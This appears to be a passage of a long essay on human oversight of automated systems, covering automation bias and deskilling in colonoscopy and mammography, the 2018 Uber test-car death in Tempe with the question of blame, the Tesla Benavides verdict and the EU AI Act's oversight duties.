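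The study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Trainees would also have improved anyway over the many months the phases covered, which could hide some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors alternated between days with software and days without, while the Norwegians were tested after their software had been permanently removed. Doctors may search less carefully when they expect the software's marks to return soon, then go back to their old habits once they know the software is gone for good. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

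A Japanese hospital more closely matched the Polish arrangement, because it installed software in half of its examination rooms and used both kinds of room for three years. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients and found that detection without software did not decline over time. Doctors who were already good detectors improved even in the rooms without software, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. Three years is long enough for ordinary practice to improve a doctor's skill, so this study too could miss a loss of skill if that improvement offset it.

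Together, the three studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely among experienced colonoscopists, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary one.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Deference is easier to demonstrate than loss of skill. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

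When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct for 19.8% of the mammograms, the moderately experienced for 24.8% and the very experienced for 45.5%. Even the very experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. That group had only five people, and a system that errs in 12 of 40 cases is much worse than anything a hospital would buy. The experiment measured how readily radiologists follow bad advice, but it cannot show how often good software would give bad advice.

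Similar experiments now use language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The training did not prevent the effect, though it may have reduced it; the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

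Explanations have not helped much either. In a 2023 experiment in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighting sometimes fell on areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which could have warned clinicians that the advice was unreliable.

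Another option is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Delaying it therefore helps doctors resist bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right when the doctor is wrong.

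Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and stop paying attention to the marks. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With software, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in the first three procedures of their day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at around 40% all day. The explanation given in the abstract is repeated alerts. If that is right, a clinic could get more from the software by reducing false alarms or giving doctors a break. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to early or late procedures.

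### What patients gain

Detection software generally helps doctors find more abnormalities. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 36.7% of patients without software and 44.7% with it. The gain in advanced growths was smaller, from 11.5% to 12.7%.

Results vary with the setting. Zhou's hospital tried a system for three months, found no significant difference and stopped using it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial in centres where detection was already high. Software did not raise the detection rate significantly there, though junior doctors benefited and doctors found more adenomas per patient, mostly tiny ones. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, another randomised trial,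 found no benefit among very experienced doctors. This fits the Norwegian result, since software can add less when doctors already miss little.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the trials may exaggerate the software's benefit. If doctors in a trial alternate between working with and without the software, and search less carefully without it, patients in the comparison group get worse care than patients ordinarily did before. In the Polish clinics, the software seemed to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate when compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but the rate with software was still 3.1 points below what the doctors had achieved before its introduction. Zhou replies that someone would have to check, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used the software.

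Finding more adenomas does not necessarily reduce cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, software leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more growths that would never have become cancer, and no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer or deaths from it. An analysis of more than three million colonoscopy visits, described in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, found fewer cancers between examinations. But it compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, and much besides software changed between those periods. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

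The evidence from breast screening is stronger. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also see the spots the software had marked. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or the usual two readers.

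Radiologists with the software found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the other group. They did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so a better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Lång's team reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new method was no worse.

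Only one radiologist read the mammograms of most women in the software group, so no colleague could catch the mistake if that radiologist trusted a low score too readily. Interval cancers did not rise, which suggests that deference did no serious damage. But these radiologists were used to reading mammograms without software, and the trial did not test whether they could still do so as well afterwards.

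### When a lost skill matters

Care with software can improve while the doctors get worse without it. Let *u*₀ be the doctors' detection rate before the software arrived, *u*₁ their unaided rate after some skill has faded, *a* their rate with software, and *s* the share of procedures in which the software is running. Average detection is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*₁. Provided *a* is higher than *u*₁, patients are better off on average than before if

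*s* > (*u*₀ − *u*₁)/(*a* − *u*₁).

With the invented rates *u*₀ = 28%, *u*₁ = 22% and *a* = 34%, the right side is 6/12, so the software has to run in more than half of all procedures. A clinic that runs it in 98% of procedures would average almost 34%. In the Polish data, *a* was 25.3%, lower than *u*₀, so running the software in every procedure would not have restored the old rate.

The average hides the lower detection rate for patients examined during an outage. In the invented clinic, the doctor has a 22% chance of finding an adenoma in one of these patients, instead of the old 28%. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems could cause such an outage. A clinic can often postpone a routine colonoscopy until the system is back, but a radiologist reading an emergency scan has to work without it.

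Unusual growths may be missed even when the software works as intended. Suppose it marks 90% of ordinary adenomas but only 20% of some flat, pale kind of growth, and the doctor finds 60% of whatever it misses. Together they find 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% of the ordinary adenomas and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the flat growths. If her own searching gets worse and she finds only 40% of what the software misses, the figures fall to 94% and 52%. A clinic that tracks only ordinary adenomas would hardly notice the change.

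Real clinics face a version of this. The usual adenoma detection rate, including the Polish one, leaves out *sessile serrated lesions*, which are harder to see and can also become cancer. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry that doctors will look for the software's marks instead of polyps. But the pooled analysis of 48 trials suggests that two of the leading systems do help doctors find serrated lesions.

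The doctors with most at stake may be trainees who have always had software mark the screen for them and never learned to search. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the next generation of operators. The early evidence is mildly reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomised trials and found that detection improved with the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but they followed only six doctors. The Norwegian and Japanese studies provide little evidence about doctors who have never worked unaided, because every doctor in the Norwegian study had already done at least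 100 colonoscopies and the Japanese study left out patients examined by novices.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that takes its title from the Polish study, argue that some loss is acceptable. They call it *skill reallocation*: when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel to the camera. This becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they need when the software is absent or misleading. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without software separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

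Such practice means that doctors miss more adenomas. If software adds eight percentage points to detection, about eight of every 100 patients examined without it leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it. A hospital that does 5% of its colonoscopies without the software lowers its average detection rate by 0.4 points. It could avoid even that loss by using recorded videos instead, although a doctor who knows she is being tested may search harder than usual.

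### Who is liable for following or rejecting the software

A doctor who uses software usually remains liable for her own negligence. In the United States and England, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below a professional standard and that this caused the harm. The doctor must defend her decision by that standard whether she followed a wrong suggestion from the software or rejected a correct one. The hospital that employs her may have to pay. The patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective, and the EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026. But a program that misses one cancer in ten is not necessarily defective, since radiologists miss cancers too.

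Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so the best evidence on how jurors might react comes from experiments with hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose gained no similar advantage.

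Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects people's judgments of a radiologist's liability for a missed diagnosis (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did when the radiologist had dismissed an AI warning about the bleed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not statistically different from the result without AI.

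For a radiologist who fears a lawsuit, dismissing a warning is therefore riskier than agreeing with the software, though agreeing gives her little protection if both are wrong. In the terms of the earlier inequality, liability raises *R*, the cost of rejecting correct advice. The cautious course is to act on every warning she isn't sure about, which means more biopsies and repeat scans for healthy people. The participants read short summaries online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with, so a real jury might well reach a different verdict, but a doctor can't know that when deciding whether to dismiss a warning.

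## The Uber test car in Tempe: a human monitor and the blame for a death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls this the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the only person inside, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Someone monitoring an automated car may have two seconds to notice a mistake and correct it, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software's reading of a scan can usually look again.

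The most detailed account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal fault.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and a laser scanner. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet from her and travelling at 44 mph.

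The software assigned each object it detected to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also made no allowance for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

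| Seconds before impact | Class and predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, no path | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other, not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
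| 1.5 | Other, not moving, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering round her is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | – | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Delay ends, alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

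Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited a second before acting, so that it could check the danger was real or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If gentler braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

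Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry had some basis, since another vehicle had run into the back of a test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

Other parts of the design may have done more harm than the delay. The software also limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The car lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when the software kept reclassifying her. In Uber's simulation, a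 later version of the software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode. The two sets of radar might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

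The NTSB also considered what an attentive operator could have done. The radar first detected Herzberg as the car was leaving a bend, where drivers do not usually look that far to the side. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, an attentive operator would probably have noticed her. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was then 243 feet away and needed about 73 feet to stop. This left 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds at that speed, in which to start braking.

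### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from behind the wheel, and the other sat in the next seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The change let the company put more cars on the road with the same staff. Vasquez had started training as a note-taker and switched to the single-operator role that October.

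The second person was a partial safeguard, since she had to look at a laptop some of the time. Even so, if two people each looked away for 34% of a trip, as Vasquez did, and their glances were independent, both would be looking away for only about 12% of it. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it awkward for Vasquez to stream a television programme.

Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera facing each operator, but its managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. They usually checked only after someone had reported a problem, so more operators had probably broken the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and the company had given her a performance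 award for the last quarter of 2017.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. It cut the maximum time behind the wheel from ten hours a shift to four.

### Why people are poor monitors

Norman Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge cited, first measured the decline of attention on long watches in the 1940s. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial one small step a second, and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

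This decline explains only a little of what happened in Tempe. Watching a street with traffic is less monotonous than watching a dial, and Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about a quarter of an hour into the trip, on the same stretch where the crash later happened.

The car's reliability is probably a better explanation. People tend to monitor a system poorly when it seldom fails, which the NTSB calls *automation complacency*. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip gave her a little more reason to expect another. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent in the same way when they decided that a car performing so well no longer needed an observer.

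Raja Parasuraman and colleagues measured how well people monitor automation in 1993. Volunteers carried out simulated flight tasks while also checking for failures in an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges missed very few. This evidence suggests that Uber made its monitor more likely to miss a failure when it gave her a second task and took away her colleague.

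A monitor who does look up still needs time to understand the situation. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers who had taken back control needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

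People can be faster in an emergency, and Vasquez had been faster earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. If an alarm had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, an equally quick response would have left Vasquez about 150 feet to stop, twice the distance she needed. The actual alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to take over, so Uber's design depended on the operator noticing the danger without help.

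Drivers of ordinary cars with assisted driving have similar trouble. These systems steer and keep a distance from the car in front, but the driver must supervise them constantly. The NTSB cited inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two such crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Carmakers have since added attention warnings. The road-safety institute IIHS reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove Teslas with the Autopilot system for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with it on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, which they could do without watching the road between warnings.

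The job's boredom is a problem even when there is no hurry. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that the work was useful. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and no one's life depended on their work. Still, a safety driver sees the result of her watching only when she prevents a crash, so after 73 safe trips she has no sign that it made any difference.

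One response is to stop relying on a monitor. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, concluded that it could not reliably hand control back to a person, and aimed for cars that need no driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who include Waymo employees, estimated that over 56.7 million miles with no one behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That evidence comes from a mature system on roads the company had selected, and it would have been reckless to remove Vasquez from the car Uber was testing in 2018.

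### Who answered for the death

Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade site, they doubted the accuracy of the collision video. The video makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better. The video's accuracy matters a great deal for judging what Vasquez could have seen, but it has little bearing on whether Uber should have disabled the Volvo's brakes or removed the second operator.

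Uber faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests. Until then, the state had asked very little of the company. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the governor's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that the state had collected no safety information from the firms testing there.

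A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car, and said the crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

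What she was looking at remains partly in dispute. Streaming service records show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. She first told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her near the time of the crash. In court, her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone in the centre console, although the camera angle did not show it there during the drive.

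If the lawyers' account is right, she was distracted by her employer's messages rather than a television show, which would shift some of the responsibility to Uber. Either way, she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by absorbing the blame. Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation.

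On 28 March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a filter had accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as intended, but then a relief valve stuck open and let water escape. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", and a presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor.

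Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy is to push the nose down. But the angle was so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made things worse. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the tubes, but not on this aircraft.

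Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Elish says automation has made flying much safer overall, and she does not oppose it.

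She also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians could not have known, since the screen showed that the machine had not delivered a dose. Investigators had spent months studying the cause before the press reported the accidents, so the newspapers blamed the computer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a dramatic accident, when there is a visible operator to blame and the technical evidence is not yet available.

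The early reaction to Herzberg's death fits this. Within days, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the safety driver. The NTSB's preliminary findings about the software and the disabled brakes came two months later. Before the final report, Elish questioned whether anyone could be expected to do Vasquez's job well.

### How much of the blame was misplaced

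Vasquez had more control than the people in Elish's two main cases. The reactor operators had a false reading, and the pilots had a warning that stopped and started at the wrong times. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road, working brakes and at least two seconds to use them. She also knew that Uber prohibited phones. Anyone's mind may wander on the 74th trip, but she chose to start a television programme before setting off, and avoiding that did not require superhuman vigilance. To that extent, she deserved the blame she received.

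The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If complacency was typical, Uber should have expected it, and the 18 operators it had already caught were more than enough evidence. But if most operators who feel that tendency resist it, it does not excuse the one who gives in. Nobody knows how many of Uber's 254 operators in Tempe resisted, because nobody watched the recordings.

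Vasquez's blame for the death does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed quantity. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death even in that car, and the Volvo's own braking system would probably have done so even with a distracted operator. A second person in the car might have called out, and a manager who had watched an hour of video might have taken Vasquez off the road weeks earlier. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That ranking is hard to justify by what would have prevented the crash, since changes by either Vasquez or Uber would probably have been enough.

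It makes more sense as a description of who was supposed to act last. But Uber made Vasquez the last to act when it removed the other safeguards, and those decisions affected every trip the fleet made. Blame was therefore most clearly misplaced in the choice of who faced a criminal court. Vasquez's conviction is defensible, and her sentence was mild for a death, but no manager had to justify in court the decision to rely on one person with a tablet instead of two people and a working emergency brake.

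There may have been legal reasons for charging the operator rather than a manager. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and it is easier to show that one woman looked at a phone than that a particular manager was criminally negligent when several had each approved part of the design. The same difficulty would arise in most organisations, so the person at the controls is easier to prosecute.

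### Experiments on blame

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Joseph Avery tested whether potential jurors share this tendency. Avery gave people eligible for jury service accounts of harm that followed a handover from a machine to a person. In one set of experiments a partly automated car crashed, and in the other a racially biased algorithm influenced a bail decision. Participants put most of the fault on the person who took over, and less on the machine, its developers or the company. They did so even when that person had so little chance of responding well that she probably could not have met any legal standard of care.

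Participants assigned too much fault to the human whether Avery asked about blame, cause or legal liability. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so a general dislike of people who fumble handovers cannot explain the result. Participants assigned more fault to actors they thought were more capable of moral choice. Most people think a machine has little or no such capacity, and the blame it might have attracted seems to go to the nearest person instead of to the people who built it.

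In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when only the driver or only the car made a mistake, participants blamed whichever had erred. When both did, participants blamed the car less than when it erred alone. Both made mistakes in Tempe, so the research suggests that Vasquez's phone use made the public more forgiving of the software.

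Avery also found that teaching participants about handovers partly corrected the bias. A court could do the same through an expert witness or a jury instruction, though the correction may not hold up in a trial where two sides argue over video of the driver's face. Vasquez was not as helpless as the people in Avery's harshest scenarios, so his result cannot show that she in particular received too much blame.

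Monitors' own sense of responsibility can also change. In *Don't blame me*, an experiment on human oversight, participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone and chose how to respond when it got into trouble. A support system narrowed their options from six to four, two or one. Those left with a single option felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but participants did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible. If a company designs a job this way, the public could blame a monitor for an outcome she feels wasn't up to her.

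### The Benavides verdict

Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also took Tesla to court.

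They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted looking for the phone.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

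The jurors still assigned most of the fault to the human, as we would expect from Avery's experiments. But after hearing weeks of evidence about the design, they also held the manufacturer partly responsible, despite the driver's obvious mistake. Because Uber settled, no jury compared its conduct with Vasquez's in this way. A jury might well have assigned Uber a larger share of the fault than Tesla received, because Uber employed Vasquez, had switched off the car's emergency brakes, and had a camera pointed at her.

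Other juries may decide differently, and because McGee's foot was on the accelerator, Tesla has an argument here that it would not have in every Autopilot crash. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

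## The legal duty of human oversight, tested against experiments

Arizona required very little of Uber before one of the company's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, is much more demanding. Companies that sell or use software for sensitive decisions must put it under human oversight, and the act lists what the overseer must be able to do. But an overseer who meets all these requirements may not improve the decisions, and experiments suggest that she sometimes makes them worse.

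The duty applies to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules, so even in Europe the duty would largely not have covered Rafaela Vasquez's job.

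Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that makes decisions counts as AI only if it infers from its input how to produce an output. A program like Cigna's PxDx, which compares a diagnosis with a list, might not qualify, even though Cigna's reviewers signed denials faster than anyone could read them.

### What the act requires

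The act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 14* (the European Commission's official copy, which includes the July 2026 amendments), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In a program that ranks job applicants, for instance, a built-in control might show the recruiter which parts of a CV lowered the score. The provider might also tell the deployer to have someone read every rejected application from a career changer, if the program is known to rank them badly.

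As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system at all. She also needs a stop button or a similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and requires the provider to enable the overseer "to remain aware" of it. But awareness may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on using AI critically, and the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice still misled them.

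The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can do serious harm.

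Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Breaches can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

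Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but a court would have to interpret it that way. The act gives the overseer authority but not the protection in the Platform Work Directive, which forbids platforms to punish people for overriding the software. Most importantly, neither article requires anyone to count how many of the system's errors the overseer catches.

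### Later dates and an unfinished standard

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also softened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and they now only have to take measures to support staff learning. The requirement to give overseers the necessary training remains.

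Some systems may never have to comply, because the act exempts those that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. But a private employer could in principle keep using an old hiring program indefinitely unless its design changes significantly.

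The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on the requirements for those systems are still to come. Spain's AI supervisory agency has already published a guideline on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

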